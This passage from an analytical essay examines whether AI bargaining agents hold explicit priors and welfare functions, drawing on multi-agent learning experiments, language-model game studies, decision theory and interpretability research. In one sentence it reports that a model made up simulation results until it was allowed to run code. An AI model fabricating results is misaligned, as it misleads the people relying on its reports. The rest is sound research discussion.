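where ∇₁ and ∇₂ measure how a payoff responds to small changes in each agent's parameters, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The first term is the ordinary one. The second works out how a change in Agent 1 would alter what Agent 2 learns next, and how that would affect Agent 1's payoff. This lets an agent learn, for example, that defecting now will teach its partner to defect. The formula contains no welfare function.

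The second algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), does take a welfare function. It trains a pair of cooperative policies that maximise the function and a separate policy that minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares what its partner does with what the cooperative policy would have done. If the partner has gained too much by deviating, the agent punishes it for a while and then cooperates again. Some agents used the utilitarian function, and others used one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total.

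The researchers scored each result by every welfare function in the comparison and kept the highest score, so that they could compare self-play with cross-play without favouring one idea of fairness. A pair that always went to Stravinsky could therefore do as well as a pair that always went to Bach. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the functions, and 0 means a complete failure to cooperate. The large drop in cross-play scores came in the bargaining problems, between agents with different welfare functions.

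The LOLA agents are the most relevant to Torges's claim that decision rules may be implicit. Nobody gave them a welfare function, but in repeated Bach or Stravinsky the researchers could still sort the agents from separate runs by which welfare function fitted each run's outcome. The evidence from the bargaining Coin Game is weaker. Nearly all the LOLA agents there fitted an egalitarian function, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for comparison. Pairing agents from the two groups caused little extra failure.

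An explicit welfare function didn't fully determine the outcome either. In Bach or Stravinsky, some amTFT agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to reach the egalitarian outcome in self-play. The researchers discarded those agents, which made the comparison cleaner. A developer who promised a utilitarian agent and deployed one of these would have broken the promise, although playing the agent against its training partner would have revealed the problem.

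All these agents were tiny by current standards. In the two concert and prisoner's dilemma games, a LOLA policy was a table with an entry for each pair of actions in the previous round. The other agents used neural networks with at most 64 units or features in a layer. The agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which two companies' negotiating agents usually wouldn't.

### Agents that can switch rules

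To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave amTFT a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function and picks again from the list if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it classes as defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that each accept both functions and pick at random have a 50% chance of matching on each try, so they soon end up at the same concert. Coordination failed in this game only when the two lists had no function in common.

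In the bargaining Coin Game, the average cross-play scores were as follows:

| | Agent 2: utilitarian | Agent 2: averse to inequality | Agent 2: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Agent 1: averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agent 1: accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Whether two different welfare functions clash can depend heavily on which agent holds which. When Agent 1 was utilitarian and Agent 2 was inequality-averse, they scored only 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 if Agent 2 accepted both functions and to 0.91 if Agent 1 did. With the functions swapped, they scored 0.92 without either agent accepting both. The likely reason is that Agent 2 gains less from the cooperation coins. When it is inequality-averse, it takes extra coins, and its utilitarian partner treats this as cheating. When it is utilitarian, it never takes them, so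 Agent 1 has nothing to punish.

Flexibility has a cost, because a stubborn partner can exploit it. An agent that accepts both functions will end up using whichever one its partner insists on. Each developer in the Bach or Stravinsky game therefore has to decide whether to deploy a flexible agent or one that insists on its favourite concert. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and the few rounds they need to do so don't matter, the average payoffs per round are:

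| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Agent 1 insists on Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each developer does better with a stubborn agent if it expects the other to deploy a flexible one, and with a flexible agent if it expects a stubborn one. The developers therefore face another bargaining problem, over whose agent will be flexible. They could agree to both deploy flexible agents, but each would then gain by secretly deploying a stubborn one.

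Stastny and colleagues trace this trade-off to the definition of an equilibrium. Suppose the developers plan on the utilitarian outcome, Bach. If Agent 1 will switch to Stravinsky whenever Agent 2 insists, Agent 2 can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by insisting, so the plan isn't an equilibrium. For the plan to be an equilibrium, Agent 1 must make sure that Agent 2 gets no more than 1 by insisting. Similarly, if the plan is Stravinsky, Agent 2 must make sure that Agent 1 gets no more than 2 by insisting on Bach. When an unexploitable Agent 1 that plans on Bach meets an unexploitable Agent 2 that plans on Stravinsky, Agent 1 gets at most 2 and Agent 2 at most 1.

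That is still much better than nothing. They would get exactly 2 and 1 on average if they went to Bach together in a third of the rounds, to Stravinsky together in another third, and to different concerts in the rest. Baumann recommends this kind of partial cooperation when agents have different notions of fairness, but the agents would need some way to coordinate on it. Stastny and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, some equilibrium policies do far worse, because each agent treats the other's rule as a breach and punishes it forever.

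Their switching agents follow a human-programmed procedure to choose from a short, human-written list of candidates. The researchers suggest that future agents might learn to discuss which principles they should use to choose between the candidates.

### Language models in bargaining games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 in repeated rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players prefer different concerts but would each rather attend together than apart. One of GPT-4's partners alternated between the two options, as people tend to do. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round instead of taking turns.

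Some other models do better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, remained largely uncoordinated. Letting the players talk doesn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved modestly over the rounds without communication and declined slightly with it.

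Two models can coordinate successfully without sharing an idea of fairness. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had each of four open-weight models play 50 rounds with a copy of itself. When the prompt asked only for a choice, three of the four coordinated almost perfectly, nearly always on player A's favourite, possibly because the prompt listed that option first. When the models reasoned before choosing, player B began to press for its own favourite and coordination got worse. More reasoning could therefore make a clash more likely if it leads an agent to notice what it is giving up.

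Sinishaw and colleagues' models also played one-round Bach or Stravinsky with copies of themselves. On a scale where 0 is the game's worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. Google's small Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, close to the worst possible result. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps when two agents need to do the same thing but can hurt when they need to take different roles. If both copies choose their own favourite concert, or both choose the other's favourite, they end up at different concerts.

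Affonso's study paired 16 models from different developers with one another. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent across all 25 models in the study, but the models were much more alike in bargaining. In cross-play, they typically demanded between 32 and 51 percent of what was available, so almost any two demands would have been compatible. This suggests that models from different developers share the convention of splitting things roughly equally. It is weaker evidence about how they would play the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, where an equal split and the largest total are different outcomes.

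Even explicit instructions to follow different norms needn't cause many failures. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) told models to be fair, greedy or selfless in an ultimatum game. Pairs of fair agents always reached agreement, and even pairs of greedy agents did so 93.7 percent of the time. Models can also divide things without talking. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two open-weight OpenAI models played a game in which both players lose if they claim the same items, and the larger model mostly avoided this. Giving the models more time to reason didn't improve the results.

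The high rate of agreement may be partly because language models give in easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), they accepted most offers, while people made concessions for the sake of fairness and agents programmed to maximise their own gains often refused. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that models playing buyers and sellers in 160 tasks reached agreement easily but had trouble finding deals that were both efficient and fair. An agent that accepts almost anything will rarely end up in a damaging conflict, but a stubborn agent can exploit it. The flexible agent's developer would therefore have a reason to train it to bargain harder, which would make a clash between welfare functions more likely.

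These experiments don't repeat Stastny and colleagues' main comparison, in which separately trained agents used different welfare functions in an asymmetric game. A suitable game for that comparison already exists. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy for language models and proves that on a small board where two players border the same neutral province, giving the province to either player can be a Pareto-efficient equilibrium.

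## Three meanings of "the policy has no explicit prior"

An engineer who says that her company's negotiating agent has no explicit prior about threats could mean three things. She could mean that the prior is not editable, because no file or setting lets someone change it from 0.05 to 0.3 to make the agent take threats more seriously. She could mean that the prior is not encoded, so no part of the network represents the probability that a threat is real, even in a form that would take experts months to decipher. Or she could mean that the agent has no single prior. It might act as if 30 percent of threats were real when a demand is in English, but only 5 percent when the same demand is in German.

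If an agent has no single prior, its network can't encode one, though it may encode several that conflict. Nobody can edit a prior that the network doesn't encode. But a network may well encode a prior without anyone knowing how to edit it.

Torges's wording fits more than one of these claims. He writes that priors may be "represented implicitly", which suggests that they are somewhere in the network but developers can't access them. When he calls priors idealisations, he allows that an agent may not have a single prior at all.

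The difference matters for step 3 of the argument, that developers can't agree on, set or check what is not explicit. If the prior is just not editable, developers can't set it by hand, but they might still learn something about it by looking inside the network. The argument can rule this out only if the prior is missing from the network or there is no single prior.

| | Set it by editing | Find it by looking inside | Infer it from behaviour |
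|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded but not editable | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Not encoded, but behaviour fits one prior | No | No | Perhaps |
| No single prior | No | Only conflicting pieces | Only for one kind of situation at a time |

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained no explicit rule to bring the queen out early. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks where the rule could be if nobody wrote it down.

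A chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early could come from the order in which it checks moves. Suppose the program checks its least valuable pieces first, and gets to the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. If it scores moves by how aggressive they are, few opening moves will score well, so it will soon get to the queen, even though the order seems likely to keep the queen at home. A programmer could read every line of the code without finding one about bringing the queen out early.

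The rule could also depend on the opponents. In another of Cummins's examples, the program uses weak tactics to fight for the centre of the board, and good opponents respond by forcing it to bring out its queen to protect its knights. He compares this to directions to his house that use only turns and landmarks. The directions don't contain his address, and the only way to find out where they lead is to follow them, in the streets or on a map.

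A negotiating agent's standard of fairness could be like that address. If an agent always ends up with an equal split because its training partners refuse anything else, a search of its network may find no preference for equal splits. With a partner that accepted less, it might take more than half. The search would fail because part of the explanation is in the training partners' behavior.

Dennett later distinguished three ways a system can represent something (summarised in Spitzer 2016, *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*). An explicit representation is a physical item in the system, such as a stored sentence, that the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A tacit representation is built into the way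 the system works. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which adds 2 and 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers arranged its circuits to give answers that agree with arithmetic. If the calculator looked up its answers in a stored table instead, its entries would be explicit representations.

In these terms, an agent that stores a record of 40 threats, 6 of them real, implicitly represents a frequency of 0.15, which anyone can calculate from the record. What Torges calls "implicit" is closer to Dennett's "tacit", and can't be calculated so simply.

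A policy can be completely readable and still contain a tacit rule. Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents in repeated Bach or Stravinsky were short tables of probabilities that anyone could read or change, but no entry was a welfare function.

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations, because the calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers designed them to do that. Cummins is stricter and holds that a system knows a rule only if it can use the rule in its reasoning and check it against evidence. By that standard, a chess program that merely executes the instruction "deploy the queen early" doesn't believe that it should.

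Developers can leave that dispute to philosophers, but they need to ask to whom a rule is explicit. An instruction in a chess program's source code may not be explicit to the program, but it is explicit to the programmer, who can delete it. The reverse can happen in a network. An agent might use one probability in all its reasoning about threats, which would make the probability explicit to the agent in Cummins's sense, even if its developers did not know how to read it.

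Explicitness also comes in degrees. In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring it by how much computation a reader needs to extract the information. Most people can read the probability 0.05 at a glance, but they need a calculator if a program stores it as the natural logarithm of the odds, −2.94. If a network spreads it over thousands of weights, they may need months of analysis. In the worst case, they can only run the network on many different threats and see what it does. Inspecting the weights then has no advantage over testing behaviour, and it makes no practical difference whether the network encodes the prior. On Kirsh's measure, a better tool for reading networks would make their priors more explicit even if the weights stayed the same.

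### Sensible behaviour and the prior behind it

The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s why an agent's behaviour can fit a prior that nobody gave it. His result applies to Target, which loses 10 by paying or 100 by refusing a real threat. Eighty percent of real threateners hire trial lawyers, as do 40 percent of bluffers. If Target can see whether the other company has hired them, it has four simple policies.

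| Policy | Average loss if the threat is real | Average loss if it is a bluff | Best if the prior for a real threat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 10 | 10 | Above 0.25 |
| Pay only if there are lawyers | 28 | 4 | Between about 0.053 and 0.25 |
| Always refuse | 100 | 0 | Below about 0.053 |
| Pay only if there are no lawyers | 82 | 6 | Never |

Paying only if there are no lawyers is a mistake whatever Target believes, because paying only if there are lawyers loses less in both cases. Statisticians call a policy admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. By Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible policy is, under certain conditions, the best policy for some prior. These conditions are met if there are only finitely many possible facts. So if training removed every inadmissible policy, the surviving agent would act as if it had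 a prior, whether or not its network stored one.

In this example, an observer who sees Target pay only when there are lawyers can infer only that its prior is between 0.053 and 0.25. To narrow that range, the observer would need to try demands of different sizes.

Wald took the losses as given. In 1954, another statistician, Leonard Savage, started from nothing but an agent's choices between options. He assumed, among other things, that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences don't go round in circles. He also assumed that if two options have the same result in some event, what that result is doesn't affect which option the agent prefers. Savage proved that an agent meeting all his conditions acts as if it had a probability P for each state of the world s and a utility u for each result. It prefers option f to option g exactly when

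Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over the possible states. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem.

Neither theorem implies that the agent contains P or u, or calculates these sums. An agent's choices could agree with Savage's formula in the same way that the calculator's answers agree with arithmetic, without the agent containing a statement of the rules. The theorems therefore make it more plausible that a network has a prior in the as-if sense, but they don't show where to edit it.

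They also apply only to agents that meet their conditions. Suppose an agent refuses to pay 10 to prevent a possible loss of 100, which suggests it puts the chance of a real threat below 0.1. The same day, it pays 30 for insurance that will pay out 100 if the threat is real, which suggests it puts the chance above 0.3. If the agent cares only about money and values each unit equally, no single probability explains both choices.

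Training may remove such inconsistencies where they lower the agent's score, but it is unlikely to remove them elsewhere. An agent that negotiated millions of ordinary contracts in training might handle prices consistently. But if it met only a handful of serious threats, training would not have made its responses to them fit a single prior, and those responses matter most for avoiding conflict.

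### The same choices from different priors

Even perfectly consistent behaviour doesn't determine an agent's prior unless we assume something about its goals. Suppose an agent can take a precaution, such as preparing a legal defence, that gains it g dollars if a threat is real and costs it c dollars if the threat is a bluff.

One agent gives the threat a probability of 1/2. It also values each dollar twice as much if the threat is real, because its company will be short of cash during a lawsuit. It takes the precaution if ½ × 2g > ½ × c, which simplifies to 2g > c. Another agent gives the threat a probability of 2/3 and values dollars the same in both cases. It takes the precaution if ⅔ × g > ⅓ × c, which also simplifies to 2g > c. The two agents have different priors but always make the same choice.

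The same trick works for any number of states. Let u(s, a) be the utility of action a in state s. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply P(s) by it, and divide u(s, a) by it. The product P(s) u(s, a) doesn't change. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies every action's expected utility by the same positive number, so the agent still ranks the actions in the same order.

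Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only because he assumed that a result has the same value in every state. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that this assumption can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In a simplified version of their example, which used bets on exchange rates, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent in both cases, it must think them equally likely. But the agent is then also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If a yen is worth the same to it in both cases, it must give the first case a probability of 2/3. The agent makes the same choices either way, and its probabilities differ only because an observer treats a different currency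 as stable.

More evidence doesn't help tell the agents apart. If both agents in the precaution example learn that the other company has hired lawyers, Bayes' rule doubles each agent's odds that the threat is real, and both now take the precaution whenever 4g is more than c. A single well-chosen test could distinguish the two models of the Responder in Clifton's ultimatum game, but no bet of this kind would work for these agents.

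Even if two such agents always act alike, the difference between their priors matters when the developers try to coordinate on the prior alone. Suppose they find a way to set both agents' probability to 1/2 and change nothing else. The agent that already had 1/2 still takes the precaution whenever 2g is more than c, but the other now takes it only if g is more than c. Giving the agents the same prior has therefore made them choose differently in some cases.

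The problem gets worse if the agent may be irrational. The agent that bought insurance but refused to pay may have misjudged a probability, or it may dislike giving in to threats. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them by looking at behaviour alone. The same behaviour fits an agent that pursues its goals perfectly and one that has the opposite goals and always does the worst it can for them. They also proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations like the second can be about as simple as any other. The observer has to assume something about the agent's goals or its rationality before inferring the rest.

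A prior can even be indistinguishable from part of a decision rule. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10 percent chance that it will look green, and Bob reverses these probabilities.

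If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer the second policy, although it is effectively a bet between them.

Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal robot must give each owner a weight and multiply it by the probability that owner gave to what the robot observes. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the robot sees red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

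This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, so the robot also behaves like a single agent that is unsure about one hidden fact. Either Alice is right about the sensors and it should serve her, or Bob is right and it should serve him. The starting weights of 0.5 are then its prior for the two possibilities. Critch calls the hidden fact a fiction, but someone who saw only the robot's choices couldn't tell whether 0.5 was a belief or the result of a negotiation between its owners.

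The robot is also an unclear case of having no single prior. If its weights stay fixed, no ordinary prior about red and green explains its choices, because the colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to anyone. A single prior does explain them if it also covers a hidden fact about whom the robot should serve. An observer with enough freedom to invent such facts could fit a prior to almost any behaviour, so saying that an agent has a coherent prior means little unless the observer first specifies what the prior may be about.

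### A planner, a game player and a trained network

Critch's robot is a planner. Someone types in the probabilities, the utilities and the weights, and the robot calculates the best policy from them. That person can also edit the prior and predict the effect. Suppose they change Bob's probability for red from 0.1 to 0.5. When the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.25. Cutting the cake in half now scores 14 and giving it all to Alice scores 13.5, so the robot cuts it in half. When it sees green, it still gives Bob the whole cake.

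Step 2 of the argument is false for such a system, and two developers could agree on its prior directly. However, Critch warns that owners may misreport their beliefs in this kind of negotiation. If Bob believes that red has a probability of 0.1 but reports 0.5, he expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 instead of 27, and Alice's expected payoff falls from 27 to 18. Critch also writes that specifying a person's utility function by hand is notoriously hard, and that a machine should probably learn both the utilities and the priors. A planner that learned its prior would lose some of the advantage of having it typed in.

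Game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go, combine a search written by programmers with a trained network. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the network estimates which positions are good and which moves deserve attention. The designers call the network's initial preference for certain moves a "prior", but it guides the search and is not a belief about the opponent's private information, which does not exist in chess.

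A negotiating agent built in the same way could have a written, editable rule for choosing between deals, but the rule would depend on learned estimates. Suppose two such agents both choose the deal with the largest product of payoffs. The first agent's network estimates that deal X is worth 5 to one side and 3 to the other, and that deal Y is worth 4 to each, so the agent chooses Y, with a product of 16 against 15. The second agent's network gives the same values for Y but estimates that X is worth 5 and 4, so that agent chooses X, with a product of 20. Their developers have agreed on the rule and can check that both programs contain it, but the agents still choose different deals. The queen came out early for a similar reason, since a readable search and a scoring method together produced a habit that neither contained.

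Some agents are a single network trained end to end to map observations to actions. A prior in such a network is almost certainly not editable in the ordinary sense, because no one designed a separate component to hold it. But that follows from how developers build the agent, and it doesn't settle whether the network encodes a prior or whether its behaviour fits a single one. Answering those questions requires experiments on actual networks, and the answers may differ between networks, or between topics within the same network. For example, an agent could have a readable probability that a customer will pay on time but nothing comparable for the chance that a threat is real.

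### When a written prior is hard to understand

Writing a prior down doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on interpreting neural networks, discusses internal variables that work like the counter in a program's loop. Someone who looks only at such a variable, or only at the program's inputs and outputs, will have trouble working out what the variable does. They have to understand the program that uses it.

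The same could be true of a prior in ordinary code. Suppose a company's negotiating program has a million lines, and one sets the probability of a real threat to 0.05. Another part decides which demands count as threats, and a third raises the probability for any company that has sued before. An engineer changes 0.05 to 0.3, and the agent behaves as before because the program classifies almost every demand as an opening offer. Anyone can read and change the number, but they can't predict the effect, so the prior isn't explicit in the sense the argument requires. Two developers could both type in 0.05 and build agents that respond differently to the same demand.

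Critch's robot is easy to understand partly because it is tiny, with two colours to see and three ways to divide a cake. A large planner might be almost as hard to understand as a network. But an engineer can search ordinary code for every line that uses the prior and follow what each line does with it. To do the same with a network, she would first have to work out which weights encode the prior.

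## What has been found of beliefs and decision rules in trained networks

Researchers have looked for beliefs and decision rules in many trained networks, most of them language models. They have asked the networks for probabilities, offered them bets, and measured and altered their internal activity. But few of the experiments involve a threat or a negotiation, and a network that handles ordinary uncertainty well might still have no stable beliefs about what another agent is hiding.

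### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder came closest to studying the kind of belief that matters here. They used transcripts of leading language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to work out who it is. Nine models each read a transcript as an innocent player would have seen it, then answered 16 questions about whether a particular player was the werewolf. One question asked for a probability, two for a rating or a range, and thirteen for decisions, such as whether to vote that player out.

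When they inferred a single degree of belief from these answers, they required that a higher number make each suspicious action more likely. Without a restriction like that, any answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any set of them. Using two numbers per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Twelve of the decisions were four decisions, each worded in three ways. In one wording, the model should act if the probability that a player is the werewolf is above a third. In another, missing the werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. In the last, the model can bet that the player is the werewolf, winning 2 points if right and losing 1 if wrong. An agent that maximises its expected score should act in all three cases or in none. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet. The most capable models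 showed little difference, and Smolin and Wilder could predict these models' answers to one wording from a formula fitted only to the other two. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

This is good evidence that a capable model can have a usable belief about another player's secret. But the model forms that belief after reading a transcript, and many combinations of prior and evidence could have produced it. The weights alone don't determine the belief either. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each reason about the same case five times and state probabilities after each attempt. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Two copies of one company's agent could therefore read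 the same patent demand and enter the talks with different beliefs.

A model's stated probability can also leave out some of what the model knows about a case. If it left nothing out, the model's decision would give no further information about the truth. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin and colleagues measured how much information the decision added, and in their heart data the amount was clearly above zero for both GPT and Llama models. They also point out that an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

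### The same question in a separate conversation

If an agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, someone can offer it a set of bets that look fair to it but lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Suppose an agent says in one conversation that a patent threat has a 0.3 chance of being real, and in another that the same threat has a 0.8 chance of being a bluff. The agent should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the threat is real, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is a bluff. It would pay $1.10 in total and get $1 back either way.

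Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three language models' forecasts of events such as elections and film ratings. They checked three rules. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, and an event can't be less likely than a narrower event it includes. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10 percent of the scenarios and its smaller Gemma 4 31B failed in one of 30.

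The contrast between these rates is striking, but they don't show how large the violations were, and even probabilities that add up to 1.01 allow a Dutch book. A model that can see its earlier answers can adjust later ones to fit, so consistency within a conversation may come from the text of the conversation and not from the weights. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. Developers who measured an agent's prior in one conversation couldn't count on finding the same prior in the next.

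Cheng and colleagues inferred small models' priors from the models' cipher guesses and from their answers to questions about people. Each question about people described a situation without enough information to settle it, and offered a stereotyped answer, an answer that went against the stereotype, and "unknown". Gemma 3 4B put most of its probability on "unknown" for questions about religion, but very little for questions about disability. The researchers fitted a separate prior for each of six topics, so they don't claim that the model uses the same prior across topics.

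Their method could also produce a prior that a model never uses. When the questions contain no evidence, the method's estimate is roughly the average of the log-odds in the model's answers. Suppose an agent gives threats in English a 0.3 chance of being real and threats in German a 0.05 chance. The log-odds are −0.85 and −2.94, which average about −1.9, so the method would estimate a prior of about 0.13. The formula's margin of error shrinks as the number of questions grows, whether or not the answers agree, so a narrow margin isn't evidence that the agent has a single prior.

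### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Even if an agent's beliefs are consistent at each moment, they may not change as Bayes' rule requires. One way to test this uses the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian agent's expected future belief equals its present one. If pₜ is the agent's probability at time t,

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything the agent knows at time t] = pₜ.

Suppose Target gives the patent threat a 0.05 chance of being real and will soon learn whether the other company has hired trial lawyers. With the figures used earlier, it expects to see lawyers with a probability of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.42. If it sees them, its probability that the threat is real rises to 0.04/0.42, or about 0.095. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.01/0.58, or about 0.017. The average, weighted by the probability Target gives each result, is 0.42 × (0.04/0.42) + 0.58 × (0.01/0.58)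 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If Target could foresee that its probability would rise on average, it would already have a reason to raise it.

The test can be run without knowing the agent's prior, because Bayes' rule gives beliefs with this property whatever the prior is. A clear violation is therefore evidence against Bayesian updating from any prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models in general are not Bayesian.

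He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for violations in language models' reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and decisions to accept academic papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a claim at each step. The researchers then fitted the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error,

where b is the belief before a step of reasoning and Δb is the change. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. If the score is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 will move upwards by 0.05 more per step, on average, than one that starts at 0.3. The model tends to become more convinced of whatever it already leaned towards.

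When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.103 for contested opinions, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.037 for forecasts. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. The format mattered more than the instruction. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, some scores were positive and others negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

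However, a positive score doesn't prove that a model updates badly. The martingale property holds for averages taken with the agent's own probabilities, while He and colleagues averaged over real questions. Suppose 30 percent of threats are real, but Target's probability starts at 0.05. Target will see lawyers 52 percent of the time, and its probability will rise to about 0.058 on average, even though it follows Bayes' rule. In the same way, a model whose first guesses were too close to 0.5 could get a positive score by reasoning well. But the researchers found that setups with scores further from zero made worse forecasts, which is evidence against that explanation.

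Errors in measuring beliefs distort the score in the other direction. If the rating model rates a first belief too high by chance, its next rating will probably be lower, which looks like a negative slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses an earlier reading of the belief to correct for such errors. It also tests whether beliefs move as much as uncertainty falls. The two amounts are equal on average for a Bayesian, so an agent will fail if its beliefs swing back and forth but it becomes no surer.

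In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by having two small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output and averaged these probabilities over answers that the model itself had generated. The averages should have stayed constant, but those of Llama 3.1 8B drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

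Llama's accuracy on a common-sense test was 78 percent when it answered normally and 50 percent when the prompt asked for repeated answers. Adding five of its own earlier answers to the prompt restored its accuracy to 78 percent and reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues reduced the drift further by training the models to match their early probabilities to their later ones. They warn that a steady belief can still be wrong, because the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning.

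Models update much better when someone gives them a prior and they have room to reason. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins, told the models the prior and the exact odds of every experimental result, and asked which family a sample came from. Models that had to answer at once gave the right family a final probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. When Gemma 4 31B could reason first, it matched the ideal throughout. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, after which it also matched the ideal.

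So a model may be able to correctly use a prior given in its prompt even if it has no consistent prior of its own. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) points out that better updating also has strategic effects, since it is harder to hide information from an agent that draws the right conclusions from evidence.

These tests of updating cover forecasts, opinions, quizzes and proteins, but not how a model revises its beliefs about a rival who may be bluffing. A rival can choose what evidence to show, so an agent that updates correctly on experimental results may still need to understand why the rival has revealed something.

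### Beliefs inside the network

A network's behaviour can fit a belief that the network doesn't encode, so some researchers have looked inside the networks themselves. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from an artificial source. The source is like a machine that prints letters and has three hidden settings. The setting changes by chance and affects which letter comes next. An observer who knows how the machine works but can't see the setting can assign a probability to each one.

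An ideal observer's probabilities for the three possible hidden settings add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point, and for one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used, the points the observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers found a linear projection of the network's internal activity that closely reproduced this fractal. The network had learned to track the hidden setting, although it was trained only to predict symbols.

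This is strong evidence that some trained networks encode beliefs. However, all the training data came from one source, and the researchers knew the right beliefs in advance. An agent that rarely meets serious threats is under much less pressure to learn the right probabilities for them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025), a later study, argues that transformers only approximate step-by-step Bayesian updating, because their design makes them combine evidence from many positions in parallel.

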